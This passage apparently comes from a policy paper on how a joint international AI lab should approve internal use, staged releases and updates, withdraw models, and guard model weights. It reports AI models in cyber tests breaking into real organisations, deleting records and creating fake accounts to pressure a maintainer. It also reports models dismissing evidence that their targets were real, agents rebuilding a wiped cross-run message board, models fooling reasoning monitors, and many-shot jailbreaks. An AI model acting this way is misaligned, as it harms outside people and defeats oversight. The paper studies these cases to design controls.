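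In 2026, several developers found that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Staff found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One outside contractor built all the exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

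| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
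| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar case with Mythos 5, but the institute had deliberately switched on the internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to the institute, these included submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A live connection was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

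Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It now thinks the models also dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The UK institute similarly found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

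Given these cases, the drafter can't count an instruction such as "stay inside the exercise" as a safeguard, so the rule has to depend on what the model can technically reach. The rule must also count tests with a live outside connection as use of the model, whatever the lab calls them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's accidental connections from the UK institute's deliberate one, but a clause that covered only tests "intended to have internet access" would have missed all four of Anthropic's incidents.

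### How far the Council can rely on the lab's word

Management will usually submit its own assessment that the risk is low with a request for wider internal use. METR's reviews of Anthropic's assessments are the best evidence of how reliable such documents are.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

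Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

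Two other reviews of the danger from automated research reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found that the report did not adequately support it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

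So the lab's conclusions held up better than its arguments. This is somewhat reassuring, but a safety assurance based on a model's limited ability no longer holds once the model improves enough. Approval of internal use should therefore lapse when a model exceeds a stated level of ability. The withheld examples are another reason to give the Council a right to see unredacted evidence.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could verify. If she is right, a clause that lets Management proceed once it "certifies that the model is safe" would provide very little protection. An auditor can at least check who has access to a model and what the model's account permits.

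### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers (those with yearly revenue above $500 million) to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

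SB 53 doesn't require permission for internal use or set limits on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. That may be reasonable for a company in a fast-moving field, but governments that own a lab can demand more than a published description of its intentions.

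The EU AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital also suggests that these duties don't cover a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. On a narrow reading of the Act, a model that never leaves the lab is exempt.

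Supporters of a wider reading can point to the conditions in that recital, since a model that runs part of customer service would fail them. They can also cite the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, which may happen months before release. The Act's exemption for testing also excludes "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines this as a trial of a system's intended purpose, and nobody intended the Claude exercises to reach real companies.

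The text supports both readings. As a non-profit research lab, EFAI might use a model internally for years without placing anything on the market, so its founders shouldn't rely on the Act to cover that period.

A treaty shouldn't rely on the word "deploy" either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, finds that in most cases the term could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use. SB 53, by contrast, uses "deploy" only for making a model available to a third party. If a treaty requires approval for "deployment" without defining the term, its members could argue about which meaning they adopted.

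### A trigger based on permissions

A better definition starts from what a model can access. The clause below applies to the same covered models as the rule on dual-use experiments.

1. Internal use is any operation of a covered model by staff, contractors or visiting officials, except in a closed test.
2. A test is closed only if the model can't connect to any system outside the test. Someone who did not build the test environment must have confirmed this, by trying to connect from inside it, since the environment last changed.
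3. Management must obtain the Council's approval before internal use exceeds any of these limits:
   - more than 50 people can give the model tasks;
   - the model can send data or commands to a system outside the lab;
   - the model works on a task for more than 8 hours, or 200 hours counted across all its copies, without a named employee checking its actions;
   - the model can change weights, training data, training code or monitoring software without a person approving each change.
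4. The limits apply to what the model's account permits, whether or not the model has used the permission.

The eight-hour limit is shorter than any of Anthropic's four incidents. The 200-hour limit exists because a lab can run many copies at once. With 200 copies running, a person would have to check after an hour. Copies can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in the OpenAI incident, agents communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. When staff wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

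Staff could get around a limit on user accounts by sharing them, or by connecting the model to the lab's chat service so that everyone can send it requests, so the clause counts the people who can give the model tasks. A lab can also easily understate the model's permissions. An agent that works under an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, so agents need their own accounts. The weakest word in the clause is "checking", because an employee can glance at a summary and click a button. Auditors could plant a few obvious violations in the logs each month and count how many the checkers report.

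The clause shouldn't stop ordinary work. A researcher could use a covered model to write robot-control code, or let it search a stored copy of the web, without a vote. Giving the same model a live browser would need approval, because a browser can send data as well as fetch it.

### Each version or each class of use

The Council could approve each version of a model separately, but a lab may produce a new version every week. The Council would then have to vote 52 times a year. If each review took four weeks, staff would always be using a version four weeks out of date, without the latest security fixes and improvements.

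It makes more sense to approve a class of use, such as "coding assistant for all staff", with a list of permissions and safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the information a developer should provide under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The same headings would work for Management's application.

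Here is how a model might move from a ten-person trial to general use in a lab of 400 people.

| Stage | People with access | What the model can do | Longest work between checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: trial | 10 | Write code in a workspace with no outside connection | 1 hour | Management |
| Week 3: pilot | 45 | Also propose changes to training code, which a person approves | 6 hours | Management |
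| Week 6: lab-wide use | 400 | The same | 6 hours | The Council |
| Week 12: overnight agents | 400 | Also change training code without a person's approval | 14 hours | The Council, in a separate vote |

If Management applies in week 2, a four-week review ends in week 6 without delaying anyone. The Council can ask for results from the pilot before it votes. A new version in week 7 needs no vote if it keeps the same permissions. The overnight agents need a vote because they exceed the eight-hour limit and remove the human check on training code.

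Approval of a class can cover two versions that have identical permissions but behave very differently. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the failed exercises as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A new version could just as easily be worse than the old one. Each new version should therefore have to pass a fixed set of behavioural tests before it replaces the old one, and go back to the Council if it does clearly worse.

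Fifty runs of each version are plenty for testers to tell an 80% rate of harmful actions from a 30% rate. They need about 500 runs of each to detect a rise from 2% to 6%, which would still triple the number of harmful actions across a lab.

### Letting safety tests go ahead

Safety researchers have a good objection to requiring approval for internal use. They need to run models with the filters off, for long periods and with broad permissions. If those tests need approval, the process becomes circular, because the Council wants test results before it votes.

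An exemption for testing solves this, but it has to depend on whether the test is isolated. Anthropic's four incidents and the UK institute's case all happened during tests, so exempting anything labelled "safety testing" would remove the rule where those models did their damage. The clause above exempts closed tests, which can start the same day with any permissions the testers choose, as long as those permissions apply only inside the test environment.

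Isolation makes tests less realistic. In the rebuilt exercise, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This was true, so the company is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. Some tests on the live internet may therefore be worth the risk. The Council could approve a standing protocol for them, as it would for tests of dangerous abilities. The protocol would include a list of permitted addresses that the network enforces, a time limit, and a person on duty who can cut the connection.

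The protocol should also require a monitor that blocks actions as they happen. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Its monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify it as a simulation.

The isolation check takes little time compared with a vote. If each check takes half an hour and the lab sets up or changes 20 test environments a week, staff spend ten hours a week on checks, and no test has to wait for the governments to meet.

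## Approving release to the public and customers

A few hundred people may use a model inside the lab, but a release can make it available to thousands of customers or millions of people. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can still switch it off after release, but some harm may already have happened, and a hospital or tax office may depend on the service.

### Releasing in stages

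Labs often give a new model to selected testers first, then to paying customers, and then to the general public. Each stage can be a separate decision because each brings in people the lab knows less about. Testers sign a contract under their own names, customers provide payment details, and members of the public may give only an email address. If one person in 100,000 wants to use the model for serious harm, a group of 20,000 customers has an 18% chance of including at least one such person, while five million public users would include about 50.

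Each stage also produces evidence about whether to approve the next. Suppose 200 testers have 50 conversations each, or 10,000 in total. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that occurs once in a million has only a 1% chance. If 20,000 customers have 50 conversations each, the rarer fault has a 63% chance too. A Council that approves all three stages unconditionally before the testers start makes its decision without this evidence.

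The stages need careful definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines "deploy" to exclude access that is mainly for developing or evaluating a model. This exception is sensible, but without a limit on numbers, a lab could use it to release a model to 50,000 customers by calling them "beta testers". A single customer can also open the model to the public, as a bank might by building it into an app used by three million people. An approval should therefore cap the number of people who can use the model, including the customers' own users.

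Approval to offer a model on the lab's servers shouldn't cover software that runs the model on people's phones, because that software contains the weights. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball lists the two as separate "distribution modes".

### How the United States moved towards approval in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusual ability to hack computers. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order required the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for a framework that would give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days, according to the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

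The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The legal forum Just Security pointed out that the administration would have needed an existing statutory power or a new law to create such a requirement lawfully.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on use by foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone until 1 July, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

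Export law was a poor fit. It can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, answers that a model has not yet written are only "potential access", which Commerce's export bureau has said doesn't count as an export. Commerce would also have struggled to put the models on its list of controlled items, because it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

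OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said this process should not become the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June, as did an analysis on the legal site Lawfare in October. Although there are only two cases, the description seems fair, since a company that expects the government to pull its model will ask permission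 first.

The review of GPT-5.6 was fairly quick, so delay was not the main problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as Anthropic itself had argued. But it calls this system arbitrary because the government acted after release and followed no clear rule. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that under secret rules, the government could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other.

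In a joint lab, the host government could favour its own ministries in the same way. The founders can prevent much of this by writing the power to block a release into the statutes, along with the tests, the deadline and the rules for early access. The lab can publish the standard a model has to meet while keeping individual test questions secret.

### What three bills would make subject to approval

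By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three versions of a federal regulator for frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. For a drafter, the main difference is what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Before a release | Who tests the model | If the government does nothing |
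|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve it | Licensed or otherwise independent organisations | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that has passed its tests can presumably go ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer decides under its own safety framework | Independent organisations | The developer can release it |

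The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the only one of the three with a full licensing system. It would turn the administration's informal practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by having government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. States could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most measures would take 18 months to start, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would apply almost immediately. A joint lab could release several generations of models in that time, so its founders should have the release rules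 ready when it opens.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most discretion to the developer, but its emergency power is the most useful model for a treaty. Under the July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the limits on this power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal authority could restrict a model on these grounds, so the June export order could not be repeated if it rested on the same kind of risk.

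### When an update needs fresh approval

An approval that covered only the exact version the Council saw would be out of date within weeks. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", defined as a change in how it deploys a model that is significant enough to make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. The definition is nearly circular, because staff have to know whether an assessment is necessary before they can tell whether the rule requires one. The bill would give the regulator 180 days to write clearer criteria.

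A joint lab needs a test that its engineers can apply on the day they finish an update. One possible wording is:

An update to a released model is a material change, and needs the Council's approval, if the new version does any of the following:

1. crosses a danger threshold in the safety framework, or scores more than ten percentage points higher on a fixed test of dangerous abilities than the version the Council last approved;
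2. can take a kind of action, or reach a kind of system, that the approval does not list;
3. answers a larger share of harmful test requests than the approval allows, for example 2%;
4. is open to a class of user that the approval does not list, such as children or patients.

The figures in the table are invented. The approved version answers 1% of the harmful requests.

| Update | New capability | New tools or permissions | Weaker safeguards | New class of user | Approval? |
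|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that cut off long answers | No | No | No (1%) | No | No |
| Letting the model read 2 million tokens at once instead of 200,000 | No (up 3 points) | No | No (1.3%) | No | No |
| Adding a tool that operates a computer's mouse and keyboard | No (up 6 points) | Yes | No (1%) | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a medical version for doctors and patients | No (up 2 points) | No | Yes (4%) | Yes | Yes |

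The bug fix is an easy case only because the bug had nothing to do with safety. Staff might also call it a bug when a filter refuses chemistry students' homework questions, but if the fix raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers to 3%, above the 2% limit, it needs a vote. In a test of 2,000 requests, a model with a true rate of 3% would exceed the limit more than 99 times in 100, and one with a true rate of 1% would almost never exceed it by chance.

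A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once. A longer window gives an attacker room for hundreds of made-up examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model may imitate them. The testers should therefore use prompts that fill the new window, because shorter prompts would test the safeguards only at the old length.

The computer-use tool needs approval even though the model has barely improved. A chatbot can explain how to transfer money, but a model with a mouse and keyboard can make the transfer. Once the Council has approved the tool with its limits, later versions can use it without another vote. Staff could try to introduce such a tool in pieces, first letting the model see the screen, then click, then type. Clicking is an unlisted action, so the clause would require approval at that step.

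Staff will probably loosen the medical version's filters, because doctors need frank answers about drug overdoses and infections. Whether it needs approval would be less clear if the filters still worked and only doctors at existing customers used it. Customers may also do the fine-tuning themselves on the lab's servers. Ball's draft statute would make the customer the developer of the resulting model, which is reasonable for liability but would leave that model outside a joint lab's approvals. The Council should approve the fine-tuning service once, on condition that the lab runs the same tests on every customer's version.

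Management could also bundle a risky feature with an urgent security fix, so that refusing the update would leave users exposed. The rules should require the lab to release security fixes separately whenever it can.

### Withdrawing a model without approval

Management should be able to withdraw a model, remove a tool or tighten a filter without a vote, because a late stop can do far more harm than a needless one. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two industries where one person can stop the work. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. A lab could give the same power and protection to a duty officer on every shift.

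The lab also has to be technically able to stop the model. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to maintain that ability. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The rule for bringing a model back affects how willing staff are to withdraw it. Suppose staff suspect a fault that, if real, would do €100 million of damage a day for five days before it became obvious, and taking the model offline costs its users €2 million a day. If staff can investigate for a day and restore the model after a false alarm, taking it offline is worthwhile once the chance of a real fault exceeds about 0.4%. If restoring it always requires a four-week vote, a false alarm costs €56 million and the threshold rises to about 10%.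 Management should therefore be able to restore an unchanged model as soon as independent testers confirm a false alarm. If the fault was real, the model's return should require the Council's approval.

Members that depend on the service need warning of planned changes, so the lab should give perhaps 90 days' notice before it retires an old model to free up chips. If a hospital uses the model to translate instructions for patients, a sudden withdrawal could hurt someone. In an emergency, however, a warning also helps attackers. If the lab announces that a model will go offline in three days because it writes dangerous malware, criminals have three days to use it. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act gives a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent.

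Members can get most of the protection they want without delaying a withdrawal. The lab can keep the previous approved version ready as a replacement, although it may have the same fault. The lab can also remove the dangerous tool instead of the whole model. Contracts should require hospitals and other essential services to be able to work without the model for at least a week.

The power to withdraw could also be misused for political ends. The host government might press Management to cut off one member during a trade dispute and call it a safety measure. Any restriction that affects some members more than others should therefore end after seven days unless the Council confirms it.

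### The Council or Management

The argument for a Council vote on release is that the members share the consequences, and a director has no mandate to accept that risk for them. For example, if an AI agent sold by the lab damages a hospital network in Poland, Polish patients are harmed and all the members may have to help pay.

The argument for leaving release to Management, under a safety framework that the Council has approved, is that governments may be slow and may decide for the wrong reasons. RANE warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. A government might also trade its vote on a release for a new data centre on its territory. And the Council isn't a neutral judge, because its members paid for the model and may be impatient to use it. A fixed framework applies the same rules to every model, but the people who write it can't foresee every new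 ability or customer.

The case for requiring the Council's approval is stronger for a new covered model's first release outside the lab, which is rare and affects every member, than for later steps that the Council can define in advance. Suppose the lab releases two such models a year, each to customers and then to the public, and makes four material changes to each. Voting separately on every release and change would take 12 votes a year. If the Council instead votes once per model on a plan that covers both releases and half of the later changes, it would need six.

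The clause could read:

1. Management may give a covered model to up to 200 named testers in member countries if the model meets the safety framework.
2. Before anyone else outside the lab can use the model, directly or through another product, the Council must approve a release plan.
3. The plan states the maximum number of users at each stage, the model's tools and safeguards, and the results required before the next stage.
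4. Management may start the next stage when independent testers confirm those results. If the model misses them, the Council votes again.

As with internal use, the Council can review the plan during the trial. The plan should also specify which customers get access first. Otherwise, management could start with translators and accountants, whose work would give the model few chances to do harm, and then present the lack of incidents as evidence that it is ready for public release.

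Even honestly reported results from customers leave uncertainty about how often serious incidents occur. If a million conversations produce none, the Council can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. With 50 million public conversations a month, there could still be about 150 serious incidents a month. The public stage should therefore begin with a cap on users, which Management can raise as the evidence improves.

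## Copying, transferring and releasing model weights

Filters, user caps and the power to withdraw a model all depend on the lab controlling every copy of the weights. Anyone else with a copy can get around these limits, and a modest amount of further training will remove the model's refusals.

Copying a model's weights costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. By contrast, pretraining such a model on 10,000 chips for 52 days costs about €25 million at €2 per GPU hour. The lab also can't get a copy back, because a recipient who deletes one file can't prove that there isn't another.

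### Five ways to move a copy

| Act | Who can run the model afterwards | Can the lab undo it? | Who should approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup within the lab | Nobody new | Yes | Management |
| Transfer to another site | The site's operators, and perhaps the host government | Usually | The Council, once per site |
| Copy for a member government | That government | No | The Council |
| Licence to a firm | The firm and its staff | Only on paper | The Council |
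| Open publication | Anyone | No | The Council |

Labs save the weights regularly during training so that a failed chip doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 52-day run that saves every three hours makes 416 copies, so a clause requiring approval for "any copy of the weights" would be unworkable. Transfers will also be routine at EFAI if it trains on public computers in several countries.

Government copies are harder to define. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the US nuclear security laboratories share. OpenAI's staff presumably can't inspect that machine freely. A joint lab should treat such an installation as a government copy, even if the lab still owns the weights under the contract.

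Under a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a lab would publish model weights while the risks were low, later license them to qualified firms in return for research funding, and finally offer the most dangerous models only through its own servers. The licensing stage is weaker than it looks, because an employee of a licensed firm may still have a copy of the weights after the contract expires or a court awards damages.

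### What members will claim

Having paid for a model is a weak reason for a government to receive a copy, because the companies that put money into EFAI could demand one on the same grounds. A copy also can't be divided, so a member that paid 2% of the costs would get the same model as one that paid 40%. The lab can instead divide computing time and guaranteed service in proportion to what each member paid.

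Security of supply is a better argument for national copies. The US export order made Anthropic withdraw its best models in June, which confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch", according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Even Britain's AI Security Institute and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance reportedly lost access (Digital Watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). When Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, it was available only to approved US government bodies and participants in Anthropic's software-security programme (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, concluded that France could not rely on its partners' goodwill (The Edge Singapore).

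The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* argues the opposite, that a country able to switch between several models is hard to coerce. Switching works when the suppliers answer to different governments. It wouldn't help against a US government order covering every American lab, or if the joint lab's model could do something no other model could.

The country that hosts the data centre can physically access a copy of the weights, whatever the treaty's terms. Forethought's proposal would put half of the proposed lab's computing in the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States might refuse, and suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. Destroying the chips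 would stop the model from running on them but would not erase a copy that the host had already moved elsewhere.

Members may also expect a copy of the weights when they leave or when the lab closes. Granting this right is dangerous because it gives a member a reason to leave just after the lab finishes its best model.

### Two nuclear precedents

Governments have shared a dangerous technology before. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill pooled American and British work on the atomic bomb. Each country needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third country or to give information about it to a third party. Scientists would exchange research freely, but a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian had to approve each arrangement for sharing know-how about large plants. The US president would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial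 benefits after the war.

The agreement gave Britain a veto but no clear right to the finished technology. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, recounts what followed. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders promised "full and effective cooperation". Prime Minister Clement Attlee thought this entitled Britain to help with its own programme, because it had given up atomic work at home during the war. President Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, not the design of plutonium plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then restricted what American officials could share.

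Britain's uranium gave it more leverage than the Quebec Agreement did. An equal split of new ore had left Britain with more than it needed while the American programme ran short, so the United States reopened talks in 1947. A new arrangement replaced the agreement in January 1948. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted.

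Secrecy further weakened the wartime promises. U.S. State Department records show that after Roosevelt's death, American officials had no authenticated text of a 1944 follow-up that promised continued collaboration and had to ask Britain for a photocopy. In 1954 the Labour politician Herbert Morrison told the House of Commons that the War Cabinet had never heard of the 1943 agreement, though Churchill pointed to a telegram he had sent to the Cabinet (Hansard (1954)). A member that gives up its own AI programme to join a joint lab should therefore get its rights in a ratified treaty that lists what it will receive.

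The Treaty of Almelo is closer to what a joint lab needs. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed it in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (UK government, 1971), which contains the treaty's text, sets up joint companies under a committee with one representative from each country. The committee must agree unanimously before anyone transfers or licenses the technology outside the three countries or exports equipment. It also approves the sites of major plants.

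The treaty covers payment and supply without letting each member use the technology as it likes. The companies must do their best to fill every enrichment order from a member country. They must fill it even if they lack the money to expand, provided that country covers the shortfall. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a member country's right to buy extra service by paying for the extra chips.

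A member could leave the Treaty of Almelo after ten years by giving a year's notice, but its duties on secrecy and non-proliferation would continue until the parties agreed on replacements. No member has left, and the official Dutch record, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* (1970), lists the same three parties since July 1971. They later brought in outsiders through separate treaties. One let the French company Areva use the process through a joint venture with Urenco, the three countries' enrichment company (UK government), and a 1992 agreement covered a plant in the United States (UK government).

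Requiring unanimous approval for exports did not prevent theft. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to other countries. Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020* covers the network as part of the company's turbulent history. Stolen model weights can be used the same day, without the years of engineering that a stolen centrifuge design still requires.

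### National copies, shared service or a trust

The founders could rule out national copies of the weights, give every member country a copy, or place copies in trust. Under a trust, custodians in several member countries would hold encrypted copies that nobody could open unless a listed event occurred, such as the host country cutting off a member's service for 14 days or the lab dissolving.

| Event | No national copies | Copies for all | Copies in trust |
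|---|---|---|---|
| The host cuts off other members | They lose the model unless a second site can serve them | They carry on | They carry on after a delay |
| A thief breaks into one government's site | The thief finds no weights | The thief gets the model | The thief gets an encrypted file |
| A member leaves | It loses access | It keeps the model | It loses access |

Each additional site that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Some government sites may be better guarded than the lab, but a thief can choose the least secure site. If each site independently has a 2% chance a year of having its weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 4% a year with two sites and 17% with nine. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help.

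Giving every member a copy of the weights would also make the rest of the reserved list hard to enforce. Any member could retrain its copy, pass it to a national company or use it for military work without asking the Council. In a discussion of its Intelsat study, Forethought notes that Intelsat's members shared all their technical information, but suggests that an AGI lab's members needn't share weights in the same way. It still sees some value in spreading the technology, because that makes it harder for one country to dominate.

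For EFAI, the best arrangement is probably to serve members from data centres in at least two countries and keep copies of the weights in trust for emergencies. The lab would have to deposit each new model with the custodians, and members would need to reserve chips to run it on. Once a year, the custodians should restore a copy on an isolated machine to check that it works.

### Splitting the key

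Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founding members, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Its draft treaty leaves the scheme out. The forum version names Shamir's secret sharing as a suitable method, which would let the lab encrypt the terabyte of weights in the ordinary way and split only the short key that decrypts them.

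Suppose a lab wants to split a secret among three people so that any two of them can recover it. The secret is 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12. The lab picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three people get f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Anyone who knows the first two values can work out the slope and then calculate f(0), which is 7. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 10 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret from 0 to 10 has a line that passes through that point.

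For six of nine, the lab replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The arithmetic now wraps around at a very large prime number. The founders receive f(1) to f(9), and any six values determine the curve. If founders 1 to 6 cooperate, for example,

key = 6f(1) − 15f(2) + 20f(3) − 15f(4) + 6f(5) − f(6)

Five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key. If each founder has a 90% chance of being available and willing, at least six of the nine will be 99% of the time, compared with 39% for all nine. If a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each share, the chance of getting at least six is about 1 in 16,000. Both results assume that each founder's availability, and the theft of each share, is independent of the others. A flaw in software that all the founders use would break this assumption and make theft much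 easier.

The shares would also let six allies unlock the model without the United States, even though it holds 52% of the votes, and let any four founders keep it locked. If the treaty also requires two-thirds of the votes by equity, the founders need a second lock to enforce that requirement.

Secret sharing protects weights in storage, but not once someone assembles the key and loads the model. A chip has to multiply by the actual weights, so they sit unencrypted in its memory or processor, where whoever controls the machine may be able to read them. Some data-centre chips decrypt data only inside protected hardware. This makes copying harder, but it may not stop an owner with physical access and plenty of time.

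This is a serious problem for Forethought's purpose, which is to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after the lab creates AGI. By then the model will probably be running in those data centres, half of which are in the United States, and training will already have produced usable weights there. Splitting the key works much better for backups, retired models and copies held in trust.

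### Near-copies and distillation

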